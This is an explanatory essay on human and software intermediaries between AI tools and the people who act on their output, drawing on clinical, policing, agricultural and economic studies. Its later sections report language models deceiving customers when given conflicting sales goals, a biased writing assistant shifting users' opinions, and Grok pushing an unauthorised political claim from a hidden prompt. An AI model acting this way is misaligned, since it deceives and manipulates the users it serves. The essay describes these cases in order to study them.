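Published error rates for such tools are hard to compare because researchers count different things. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained something made up and 47% left out something relevant, though the average potential for harm was low. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cites another in which 1.47% of the sentences in clinical notes were made up. The 42% and 1.47% figures are closer than they look, because if each sentence had a 1.47% chance of being made up, independently of the others, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one made-up sentence.

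A hospital can make its checks repeatable by asking clinicians in advance what a good output must contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians listed the key facts for discharge summaries, and a panel of language models checked whether each summary included them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) instead lists 59 kinds of error to look for in draft replies. Both lists cover only what somebody thought to include, so checks based on them can miss other problems.

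### Knowing the ward, and being too far from it

The main argument for informaticists is that they can notice when a tool doesn't fit their hospital. Deliberato and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a sepsis model that raises too many alerts for patients with chronic kidney disease. An informaticist working in the intensive care unit could spot the pattern and adjust the alerts before staff started to ignore them. Real cases support the argument. Wright recognised the thyroid fault because he knew what the alert should do, and local testing exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model. After their study, the NYU team worked with Epic to add links from the facts in a draft to the original notes, so that doctors could check them quickly.

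However, many hospitals have no clinical informaticists. Deliberato and colleagues report that few European countries formally certify doctors in informatics, and that training in most low- and middle-income countries consists of short courses and learning on the job. Even where certification exists, some hospitals have no specialist and may rely on the vendor's recommendations, which had drawbacks in the case of the sepsis model. Zhang and colleagues warn of a similar gap between US health systems that can afford specialised teams and those that can't. Deliberato and colleagues work in informatics departments themselves, and they don't compare results at hospitals with and without certified specialists, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

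There is less direct evidence that informaticists are overloaded. Ohio State's team stopped revising its prompts partly because it was short of time and resources. At Duke, clinicians wrote 46,485 different prompts in 11 months, or about 140 a day, far more than a small team could check by hand.

Informaticists' distance from the ward may be a bigger problem than their numbers. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that clinicians often knew about malfunctions when software developers and the hospital's safety leaders did not. An informaticist who hears about problems only through a committee could easily be just as unaware. Deliberato and colleagues suggest that intensive care units set up informatics subcommittees co-chaired by a working intensive care doctor, which would give clinicians a direct route to the people who control the settings. The nurse needs a similar route, so that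 when a patient is missing from her list she can tell someone who can change the prompt.

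## Explaining the AI's output to the people who act on it

The nurse will eventually ask why a particular patient is on her morning list. The informaticist may know, or he may have only the model's one-sentence explanation and his own guess. The trial with ten medical scenarios found that people who read an AI's answers on their own often misjudge them, so a good explainer could help her a great deal. But the explainer also chooses how much of the output to pass on, and can change it.

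The most detailed account of this practice comes from a study of the Dutch police. *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (Waardenburg, 2021) describes 31 months of fieldwork with a department of about 15 intelligence officers at a station in a large city. The research included 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews with intelligence officers, data scientists, managers and patrol officers. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva also published the study as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (2021).

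### A map that managers didn't read

The intelligence officers had to explain the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the police's own data scientists had built. CAS divided the country into squares 125 metres across and estimated how likely burglary, car theft and other common crimes were in each. It used 28 variables about past crime and 19 about the local population, such as the average house price. Squares with a high enough estimate appeared in colour on a map.

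The police wanted local managers to use these predictions to decide where to send patrols, but the managers never really looked at the map. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists worked in a different building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year. They expected the officers to work out why a crime was likely in a certain place, but didn't think that required knowing how CAS had made the prediction.

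### From copying predictions to replacing them

At first the officers were what Waardenburg calls messengers. CAS covered four types of crime, each with its own menu of time slots for the week. To write one weekly overview, an officer made 168 menu selections and typed whatever appeared on the map into a Word document. The officers included everything because they didn't know what managers needed and were afraid of omitting a prediction that might come true. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

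The officers then became interpreters and tried to learn more about CAS and police work. They asked the data scientists for a tool to show what had produced each prediction. One officer said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists sent the full list of variables, but it didn't show which ones had mattered for a given square. They maintained that the mathematics was probably beyond human reasoning.

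The officers asked because they needed to know why the system predicted a burglary in an area to decide what to do about it. One of them, whom Waardenburg calls Fred, explained that if a prediction came from past burglaries, patrols could drive around the area. If it came from signs of wealth, the police would do better to warn residents and get them to improve their locks.

So the officers looked for causes in police records, and some of their reasoning was good. Burglary victims who had been out all day could often give only a time range, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS used the start of that range, which would explain why it so often predicted burglaries in the morning. When they suggested another method, the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas closed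 to cars, the lead data scientist insisted that there was a car park there.

The officers had much more success with the police. They printed out predictions, sat down with patrol officers and asked what kind of locks the houses had or who lived there. They learned that managers wanted short, concrete advice, preferably with the names of suspects, so they cut the average overview from 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two. They deleted predictions that made no sense to them and added details from their own searches, such as outdated locks or a possible suspect. Managers liked the result and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of regular meetings.

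During this period the station won a national award because burglaries had fallen by 47% in a year. Managers gave CAS much of the credit, though Waardenburg points out other possible reasons, such as criminals moving to cybercrime.

In the end the officers became curators, who replaced the predictions with their own judgement. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted police reports and showed past patterns. The tool couldn't predict anything, but they could see how it worked. One officer, Wendy, said that they now identified the problem first and then checked whether CAS's predictions matched. Their advice shrank to a single slide with no source. Managers looked at their phones during the presentation but usually sent patrols where the officers advised.

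Only the intelligence officers knew about the change. The head of their department had told them to keep such choices away from managers, who just needed a clear recommendation. One manager kept praising CAS for giving direction to police work, and the data scientists believed the officers were making its predictions meaningful to the police.

### How much depended on a system nobody could see into

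Waardenburg's explanation starts from the idea that a translator between two groups has to understand both. The officers could learn what managers needed by talking to them, but couldn't learn how CAS reached a prediction. They became steadily more useful to managers but no better at explaining CAS, and eventually stopped trying to explain it.

This fits the events well, but CAS was less mysterious than it sounds. It used logistic regression, one of the easier methods in machine learning to inspect. If p is the estimated probability of a crime in a square, the model has the form

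log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇.

Each x is the value of one variable for that square, and each b is a weight calculated from past data. To find out why a square scored above average, someone could take each variable's distance from its average, multiply it by its weight and sort the results. Two invented squares show what this would have told Fred:

| Contribution to the score, compared with an average square | Square A | Square B |
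|---|---|---|
| Recent burglaries | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| House prices | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| All other variables | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Total | +2.0 | +2.0 |

Both squares would be the same colour on the map, but Fred would send a patrol to the first and advice about locks to the second.

Such a breakdown has limits. When two variables rise and fall together, the model can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The breakdown also explains only why CAS gave a street a high score, which may not be why burglars choose it. Waardenburg adds that the amount of data and the number of predictions made the logic opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. Still, the officers had asked for roughly this kind of sorted list of contributions. Much of the barrier seems to have been organisational, since the people who could have produced the list didn't think the officers needed it.

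### Systems that give reasons

A language model can give a reason with every answer, and the nurse's tool could write a one-sentence reason beside each name. Reasons like these would have given the intelligence officers a better starting point than a guess, and might have made it easier to show the data scientists where CAS was going wrong.

The rest of the story could easily happen again. Managers who ignore a colleague's explanation probably won't read a model's. They would still want five time slots instead of 28, so somebody would have to choose which five. The officers would still know things that weren't in the system, and managers would still reward them for confident, usable advice.

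A language model's stated reason may not be the real one, because the model writes its explanation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by producing plausible text. It might list a man mainly because he is 84 and then write that it listed him because his notes mention stairs. The informaticist can test this by deleting the mention of stairs from a copy of the notes and running the tool again. If the man is still on the list, the mention of stairs wasn't decisive, though it may have contributed, since he could have qualified on both grounds.

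Human explanations can mislead in the same way. When an intelligence officer wrote "outdated locks" beside a prediction, the officer had found that detail separately, without knowing what CAS had used. A manager could easily take it as the reason CAS had picked the street. A plausible reason like this may do more harm than no reason, because the manager has no cause to ask for another.

### Nurses who passed on sepsis warnings

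Nurses at Duke University Hospital also had to relay predictions they couldn't explain, but they kept doing it. The predictions came from Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning, a method whose workings are hard to interpret. According to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, the system estimates every hour how likely an emergency patient is to develop sepsis within the next four hours.

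Doctors sometimes met the warnings with indifference or suspicion. When they asked one of the nurses, Dina Sarro, why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm", as she says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. The warnings also upset the usual relationship between doctors and nurses. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) uses the term repair work for how the nurses dealt with such problems. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules, for instance, and developed new routines that made the warnings easier for doctors to accept.

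The doctors knew that an algorithm had raised the warning, and they could examine the patient themselves. The police managers couldn't check a prediction of next week's burglaries by looking at the street, and by the end they didn't know whose prediction they were acting on.

The nurses' effect on patients is harder to establish because the evidence about their role comes from interviews and observation. Elish (2018), an earlier paper on the project, drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. A review, *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, credits Sepsis Watch with better care, but its treatment figures are from before the system's launch. Even good patient data might not isolate the nurses' contribution. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared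 6,217 sepsis patients in San Diego before and after the hospitals introduced a different alert for nurses, so it tested the alert and the nurses' response together.

### Chatbots with a human check

Some systems give an intermediary an official chance to correct the AI. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana in which extension officers (civil servants who advise farmers) review an AI's advice on pests before farmers receive it. CataractBot, at an eye hospital in Bangalore, answers questions about cataract surgery immediately and marks the answers as unverified until a doctor or patient coordinator has checked them. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) analyses 24 weeks of its use.

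In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) describe a 107-day test of the chatbot of that name, which serves community health workers, in the Indian state of Rajasthan. The workers have three to four weeks of initial training and advise people in their villages. The bot answers from approved documents and forwards a question to the workers' supervisors only when it has no answer.

| | Ghana's pest advice | CataractBot | ASHABot |
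|---|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 30 officers and 36 farmers, in surveys | 318 patients and carers, 7 experts | 20 health workers, 15 supervisors |
| When the human answer or check arrives | Before the farmer sees the advice | After 2 hours 40 minutes, on average | After 59 hours, on average |
| What people changed | 19 of 135 drafts | 14.8% of medical answers, 28.1% of practical ones | Supplied 19 of 264 missing answers |
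| Outcomes measured | Only farmers' and officers' own estimates of crops or money saved | None | None |

The Ghanaian officers mostly added local knowledge. Of the 19 drafts they changed in substance, 16 needed pesticide details, such as a local brand name or the amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer. Nine needed more on safety, and nine needed advice on inspecting or weeding the field. These edits were probably useful, since a farmer can do little with the name of a chemical if he doesn't know what to ask for in the shop.

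The officers accepted the other 116 of the 135 drafts, or 86%, but some of those may have been wrong. Li and colleagues treated the officers' decisions as the standard of correctness, so any mistake an officer missed counted as a success. The drafts also came from training workshops, where officers had more reason to read carefully than they might on a working day. Each officer supports about 1,500 farmers on average. Of the 36 farmers, 34 agreed that an officer's check made them trust the advice more, but that trust would be misplaced if busy officers began approving drafts without reading them.

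An officer's approval can also apply to later cases, though she may think she is answering only one farmer. The system stores approved advice and reuses it when a new report matches on crop, pest and growth stage and is similar enough otherwise. In a simulation with 1,240 reports, it reused stored advice for 59.6% of them.

At the eye hospital, a correction sometimes replaced one doctor's preference with another's. CataractBot told patients they could wash their hair ten days after surgery. One doctor approved this answer, and another changed it to two weeks. Both answers went into the bot's source material. The bot then gave "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10–14 days", and doctors kept correcting it. But about two-thirds of the corrections to medical answers added new information, and the share of all answers that experts approved rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four.

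Experts also skipped questions. At the eye hospital, they never checked a quarter of the practical answers, compared with 1.3% of the medical ones. ASHABot's supervisors ignored most of the requests they received. Some feared being blamed if they put on record that they didn't know something. The bot passed on an answer only after at least three supervisors agreed, and by the time it arrived, the health worker had usually found one elsewhere.

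The health workers who used ASHABot were intermediaries, because they passed its answers on to villagers. One worker met two women who feared that a contraceptive injection would make them permanently infertile. She asked the bot, explained its answer and showed it to them on her phone, and both came for the injection the next morning. The women could see where the information came from and had someone they knew to explain it.

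Human knowledge didn't always improve on the bot's answers. The most active user believed people should take iron tablets at night after food, while the bot recommended the morning on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and she kept to the old advice. She also rejected the bot's statement that her job included helping victims of violence to get care and legal aid. Ramjee and colleagues judge that the bot was right both times. The iron case shows that asking a more senior person can confirm a mistake, though two cases from one user are too few to tell how often human knowledge fails to improve on the bot's answers.

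### Distortion or correction

Whether an intermediary's changes make a system's answers more accurate depends only on the answers he changes. Suppose he changes a share r of them. Let h be how often his versions are right, and m how often the originals would have been right in those same cases. The share of right answers then changes by

r × (h − m).

If an intermediary changes 20 of an AI's 100 answers, and 14 of the new answers are right, compared with eight of the originals, six more people get a right answer. This holds even if the intermediary would have done worse than the AI on the other 80. The Ghanaian officers could well be in this position, since they changed one draft in seven and mostly added information on which they were likely to be more reliable than the AI. The Dutch intelligence officers ended up replacing CAS's predictions altogether, so to improve on CAS they had to do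 better than it across all their advice, which is much harder.

Nobody knows whether the officers' advice was better than CAS's predictions. The officers preferred their own estimates of crime times to those from CAS as "more explainable", but Waardenburg doesn't report which were right more often. Burglaries fell while the officers were still interpreting CAS's predictions, so the fall doesn't show whether their own estimates were better. Counting later burglaries wouldn't show this either, because patrols went where the officers advised. If the patrols prevented burglaries there, good advice would look wrong. A fair test would randomly assign patrols to follow CAS in some weeks and the officers in others.

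People who act on a recommendation need to know whose judgement it is, even when it is accurate. A manager who knew that a recommendation was Wendy's could have asked what she had seen, or compared her record with that of CAS. If the officers' judgement was better than CAS's, the patrols benefited from their corrections, but because the corrections were hidden, a weak system looked good. The data scientists then had no reason to repair it, and the people deciding whether to keep it were misled about how well it worked. If the officers' judgement was worse, managers lost the better advice from CAS without knowing they had a choice.

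An intermediary who is open about changing the AI's output can still be wrong, as the iron tablets show, but other people can see the disagreement. On the ward, the informaticist may have good grounds for removing a patient from the morning list because he thinks the model has misread the notes. He could cross the name out, leaving it legible, and add his initials and his reason. The nurse can then look at the patient and put the name back if the informaticist is wrong.

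## Intermediaries with interests of their own

An informaticist who crosses out a name and initials the change is trying to get the list right. Other intermediaries want that too, but they also want a sale, a renewed contract, influence over what people think, or less work. Their errors are therefore mostly in the same direction, unlike the random errors in the earlier example of a garbled request. A client who knows this can allow for it, and economists have worked out how much information still gets through.

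### How much a biased engineer can convey

Suppose a vendor's engineer has tested a tool and knows its quality, which is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The client doesn't know the number, but has to rate the tool to decide how widely to use it. The client wants the rating to equal the quality. The engineer wants it to be 0.1 higher, perhaps because her bonus depends on how many wards adopt the tool. If x is the quality and a is the client's rating, their losses are:

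client's loss = (a − x)²

engineer's loss = (a − x − 0.1)²

This is the standard example of the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). The model assumes that the engineer's messages have no direct effect on her own payoff and that the client can't check them. Economists call this cheap talk.

The engineer can't credibly report an exact number. If the client believed her, she would report a quality of 0.6 for a tool whose quality is 0.5. A client who expected that would subtract 0.1, so the engineer would say 0.7, and so on.

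She can credibly say whether the tool is "poor" or "good", provided the line between them is in the right place. Call the cutoff c. A client who hears "poor" knows only that quality is between 0 and c, so the best rating is the middle of that range, c/2. After "good", the best rating is (1 + c)/2. An engineer whose tool is exactly at the cutoff must have no preference between the two words, which means that her ideal rating, c + 0.1, is halfway between the two ratings:

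c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 0.25 + c/2

This gives c = 0.3, with ratings of 0.15 for "poor" and 0.65 for "good". The engineer now has a selfish reason to be honest. If her tool has a quality of 0.2, she would like a rating of 0.3. Saying "poor" gets her 0.15, which is 0.15 too low, but saying "good" gets her 0.65, which is 0.35 too high.

Three categories won't work. An equation in Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, the notes for a course at MIT, implies that each category must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three categories would then take up at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the scale is only 1 long. The same equation gives the limit for other biases:

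| How much too high the engineer wants the rating | Most categories she can convey | Client's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so nothing | 0.29 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.) These are the best outcomes the model allows. The client could also ignore the engineer altogether, who would then have no reason to say anything useful.

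Despite the engineer's bias, the client's ratings average 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, which is the true average quality. But the bias removes detail, and both sides would be better off with more of it. The client might do better by letting the engineer choose the rating, which would then be about 0.1 too high, a smaller error than 0.18. So a hospital that lets a vendor choose its settings isn't necessarily naive if the vendor's interests are close to its own.

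### Adding someone to the chain

A message often passes through more people before it reaches the client. Suppose the engineer reports to an account manager, who wants ratings to be 0.8 higher than the true quality. When he hears "poor", he expects a quality of 0.15 and would like a rating of 0.95. The rating for "good" is closer to 0.95 than the rating for "poor" is, so he says "good" whatever he hears, and the client learns nothing from his report.

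A less biased account manager would do no harm. He passes on "poor" honestly as long as 0.15 plus his bias is no more than 0.4, the midpoint between the two ratings, so his bias can be as high as 0.25, two and a half times the engineer's. He has only two words to choose from, so he can't exaggerate slightly, and a large exaggeration would overshoot.

*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) analyses chains like this in general. It first considers pure strategies, in which a person always responds to the same information in the same way. In that case, adding an intermediary can't improve communication, and the order of the intermediaries makes no difference.

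Mixed strategies, in which people sometimes vary their response to the same information, can give a different result. Take an engineer who wants the rating to be 0.3 too high, so that she can't convey anything directly. Her report now goes through the hospital's informaticist, who wants ratings to be 0.1 too low because he has to handle the complaints if a tool disappoints. The formulas in Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2011), in *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk*, lead to this outcome:

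1. The engineer says "poor" if quality is below 0.2 and "good" otherwise.
2. The informaticist always passes on "poor", but changes "good" to "poor" 37.5% of the time.
3. The client gives a rating of 0.4 after "poor" and 0.6 after "good".

None of the three can do better by changing only their own strategy. Because the informaticist downgrades some decent tools, a "poor" rating is less damning, so the engineer is willing to admit that a tool is bad. The client's average squared error falls by 12%, from 0.083 to 0.073, a small gain that would not occur without the informaticist.

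No informaticist would decide at random whether to downgrade a report, but Ambrus and colleagues show that much the same thing happens if the others are slightly unsure how biased he is. Some informaticists would downgrade the report and others wouldn't, and nobody else knows which kind he is.

The direction of the informaticist's bias matters. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, proved that, whatever the bias between the expert and the client, some self-interested mediator serves the client as well as the best impartial one could. An impartial mediator follows a fixed rule, which may include adding noise. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) summarises Ivanov's results as showing that a mediator can help if he is biased in the opposite direction from the expert, but not if he shares the client's interests exactly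 or is biased in the same direction as the expert but less strongly.

Mechtenberg and Münster found an exception. A mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert, but more strongly, can help if nobody else knows whether he is biased. An expert who exaggerates then risks that the mediator will exaggerate further and produce a rating too high even for her. The mediator helps only if the expert could have conveyed some information without him.

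A hospital can't measure its staff's biases precisely enough to use this result to choose reviewers. The result does suggest that a vendor may be more candid with a sceptical reviewer than with a neutral one, which is worth testing.

### What the model leaves out

Many claims about AI tools can be tested, which removes much of the engineer's freedom to exaggerate. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one extreme and verifiable disclosure, in which people can withhold information but can't lie, at the other. The engineer's refusal to show test results suggests that they are bad, but only to a client who knows that the results exist and understands what they measure.

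Working with the same people repeatedly also discourages exaggeration, because an engineer who oversells a tool this year may not be believed next year. This deterrent is weaker when the engineer leaves after 45 days, as in Amazon's projects, or when the tool's failures are hard to see. A hospital that never learns which patients a tool missed has no reason to stop trusting the person who recommended it.

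The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the client knows exactly how biased the engineer is. A nurse may not know that the engineer has a sales target, and if she takes an inflated figure at face value, she overrates the tool as well as losing detail.

A client can learn more from a biased engineer by asking her to compare options. In an example from Wolitzky, a seller has two products, and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which product sells, so she has no reason to lie about which is better. If she names the better one, the chance of a sale rises from one in two to two in three, and the buyer gains as well. A hospital could likewise ask a vendor's engineer which of two wards would benefit more from a tool. Her answer deserves more trust than her opinion of the tool as a whole, unless the vendor would earn more from one of the wards.

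Asking two people separately can help too. In another example from Ambrus and colleagues, the engineer tells two account managers, each with a bias of 0.8, and both report to the client. Either manager alone would ruin the message, but together they can preserve it because the client can respond to conflicting reports by assuming the worst, which hurts both managers. This fails if the managers agree on a story first, which two people who work for the same vendor could easily do.

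A contract can fix in advance what each person must measure and report. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) studies chains in which everyone publicly commits to such a rule. The original sender never benefits from having one mediator, but adding a second can reduce the sender's loss. The first mediator may pass on all the information unchanged if altering it would lead the second to alter it further.

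### Engineers who work for the vendor

A forward deployed engineer has a better incentive than a salesperson, because the engineer has to make the product work in front of the people who use it. If staff abandon the tool, the customer probably won't renew the contract. The engineer can also get changes made that an outsider can't. The Dutch intelligence officers never got a useful breakdown of their crime predictions from the data scientists, who worked in another building. An engineer from the development team who sat with the officers might have written one in an afternoon.

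A tool can be popular with staff and help get a contract renewed without being accurate. The police managers were happiest with the crime prediction system when the officers were deleting many of its predictions. An engineer whose employer measures success by the number of active users would have reported a success during that time.

A vendor that can choose the definition of a disease, the patients and the threshold can make its tool look good without lying. Epic's definition of sepsis, for example, seems to have helped its first model look better in the company's published figures than in independent tests. This case is about a company's figures, though, and an engineer who sees the tool fail every day may be more candid than her head office.

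A customer's own staff find it easier to recommend against buying, as Ohio State's clinicians did with the drafted replies to patients. An engineer from the vendor could have seen the same faulty drafts as a reason for more revisions. Her employer is also unlikely to welcome her saying that a rival's system, or a spreadsheet, would do the job better. In the model's terms, her bias on that question is probably too large for her answer to be very informative.

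The customer may also become dependent on the vendor without anyone intending it. The vendor's engineer tunes prompts, thresholds and connections for the vendor's model, and they may not work with another. Even an update to the same model can make a prompt work less well. A hospital that wants to change supplier therefore has to repeat much of the testing, and if only the engineer understands the settings, it may have to pay the vendor to explain them.

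No study seems to compare engineers employed by vendors with in-house staff or independent consultants on the same kind of project. Until one does, a customer can protect itself fairly cheaply by choosing its own test cases, keeping some of them from the engineer until the tool is finished, and having someone who doesn't work for the vendor mark the results.

In-house staff have interests too. An informaticist who spends his mornings answering complaints about false alarms has a reason to raise the alert threshold, even if the tool then misses more patients.

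### Instructions the user can't see

A deployer can write its interests into the system prompt, which then acts as an intermediary in every conversation. The landlord with the repairs chatbot saves money if fewer problems count as emergencies, so it could tell the model to suggest that tenants with damp open a window and wait two weeks. A tenant would see friendly advice and no sign that it was meant to save the landlord money, whereas the client in the cheap-talk model knew there was a bias to allow for.

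Companies often keep these prompts secret. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) cites Microsoft workshop material that advises developers to have a model decline requests for its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent". Prompts can also change quickly. Within months, Anthropic's prompts for Claude went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic examples. Anthropic publishes those prompts, so users could have found the change, but a tenant has no such record.

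Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, mostly for single-purpose chatbots, and surveyed 109 people about examples. Only 12% had neither known nor suspected that system prompts existed. About 84% saw risks in them, and respondents worried most that companies would build in a biased view of the world.

| What people wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| Some transparency about system prompts | 89% |
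| Some control over them | 79% |
| To set preferences without writing the prompt | 20% |
| To choose from ready-made options | 15% |
| To edit the prompt without restriction | 8% |

The 89% includes 21% who wanted transparency only in some situations, such as when the AI gives medical or legal advice. Most participants (73%) accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks. Because 44% of them used AI at least daily, their views may not represent those of tenants or nurses who seldom use it. Seeing a prompt might help less than people expect, since even the repairs manager couldn't predict from her own prompt what the model would do.

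Experiments suggest that models often follow instructions that work against the person they are talking to. In *AI-LieDar*, Su, Zhou and colleagues gave language models goals that conflicted with honesty, such as selling a used car with a fault. Every model was truthful less than half the time. Another model played the customer, and the models tested are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current products.

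Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested the effect on real people in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Those people's posts moved towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

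### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects on the social network X. The next day xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, which was hidden from users, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's review process and broken its internal policies. xAI didn't name the person responsible.

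The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock. People noticed the change quickly because the answers were so far off topic. If the instruction had applied only when somebody asked about South Africa, it might have lasted much longer.

Publishing the prompt did make later changes easier to follow. After Grok produced racist and hateful posts in July 2025, Neumann and colleagues traced the next week's edits to its published prompt. On 9 July xAI deleted a line that encouraged well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. On 12 July it added a similar one, and on 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Neumann and colleagues also date the explanation about unauthorised changes to July, but xAI gave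 it in May. Outsiders could see what had changed, though only after the damage, and they still had to trust that the published prompt was the one in use.

### Whose instructions the model should follow

Model companies set limits on what a deployer can tell a model to do. OpenAI publishes its limits in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among the five core values in the version of 29 October 2026. When the humans disagree, the higher-ranked one prevails. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The developer is usually the deployer or someone the deployer has hired.

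OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of the company's rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new version with the previous one and finds this hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". One rule did move down the hierarchy, so users can now explicitly override the requirement that models control the side effects of their actions and tell people about them. Since developers outrank users, a deployer can presumably override it too.

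Anthropic's constitution for Claude, in the version it published in January 2026, treats the deployer rather like an employer whom a new member of staff has reason to trust. Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. A deployer can limit Claude to certain topics, give it a different name and personality, keep the system prompt confidential, and decide how much users may adjust. It can't turn Claude against the users' basic interests. Whatever the deployer wants, Claude should:

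- tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere
- give basic safety information or refer people to emergency services when a life is at risk
- admit to being an AI when someone sincerely asks
- refuse to deceive or manipulate users in ways that harm them
- refuse to take part in clearly illegal acts against users, such as collecting their data without authorisation.

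Under these rules the landlord could stop its chatbot from discussing compensation, but a tenant who asks about it should at least learn that the chatbot can't help with that. A tenant who smells gas should get safety advice whatever the prompt contains. The instruction to open a window and wait is harder to judge, because it is reasonable advice for a steamy bathroom but dangerous when a baby sleeps in a mouldy bedroom, and the wording doesn't show the model whether the landlord wrote it to help tenants or to save money.

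Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". A deployer can also avoid such rules by running an open-weight model on its own computers and retraining it as it likes, and the chat window would look the same to the tenant.

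## When the AI system does the translating

If a model could work out what the nurse meant from her own words, she might not need an informaticist to translate for her. Three kinds of software already do part of his job:

- A **rewriter** turns a user's request into a fuller prompt before the model acts on it.
- An **optimiser** tries many versions of a prompt on example cases and keeps the one with the best score.
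- A **questioning model** asks the user about missing details before it starts work.

### An experiment with copied images

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment that tested a prompt rewriter on people who knew exactly what they wanted. Each participant saw a target image and tried to reproduce it by writing prompts for an image generator. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and could triple their $4 payment by finishing in the top fifth. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

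The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three systems. One group used DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model. Another used the newer DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction not to change their prompts. The third group also used DALL-E 3, but GPT-4 rewrote their prompts first, which was OpenAI's default for developers. Participants didn't know that their prompts might be rewritten.

Software scored how closely each copy matched its target, and the researchers averaged ten images per prompt.

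| System | Average gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 with participants' own words | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting | 0.0069 |

Rewriting therefore removed 58% of the gain from the better model, or 0.0095 of 0.0164 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). The full gain was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and people with the rewriter still did better than those with DALL-E 2.

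Jahani and colleagues ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3 to find out where the gain came from. The change of model alone raised similarity by 0.0084, about half the gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, partly by writing 24% more. The adapted prompts gave no detectable benefit on DALL-E 2.

The researchers read GPT-4's versions and found that it had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed the meaning. OpenAI intended the rewriting to improve image quality, but these participants wanted a faithful copy. GPT-4 also couldn't see the target, so any detail it added was a guess. Hidden rewriting may have made learning harder too, because a participant who changed one word couldn't tell whether that word or GPT-4 had altered the picture. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

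### Newer rewriters

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but developers still have to stop rewriters from changing what people asked for. *Maestro* (2025) warns that a language model may treat a fantastical request as illogical and "fix" it. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), the researchers told GPT-5.1 to preserve the original intent without broadening or narrowing the question.

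A rewriter can also learn from results. *PEvolve* (2026) describes one that writes several prompts for the same request, generates an image from each, and draws general rules from what worked. On all three kinds of task tested, it did better than it had with its initial rules, but that doesn't tell us whether people would have done better with their own words. No one seems to have repeated the image-copying experiment with a current rewriter.

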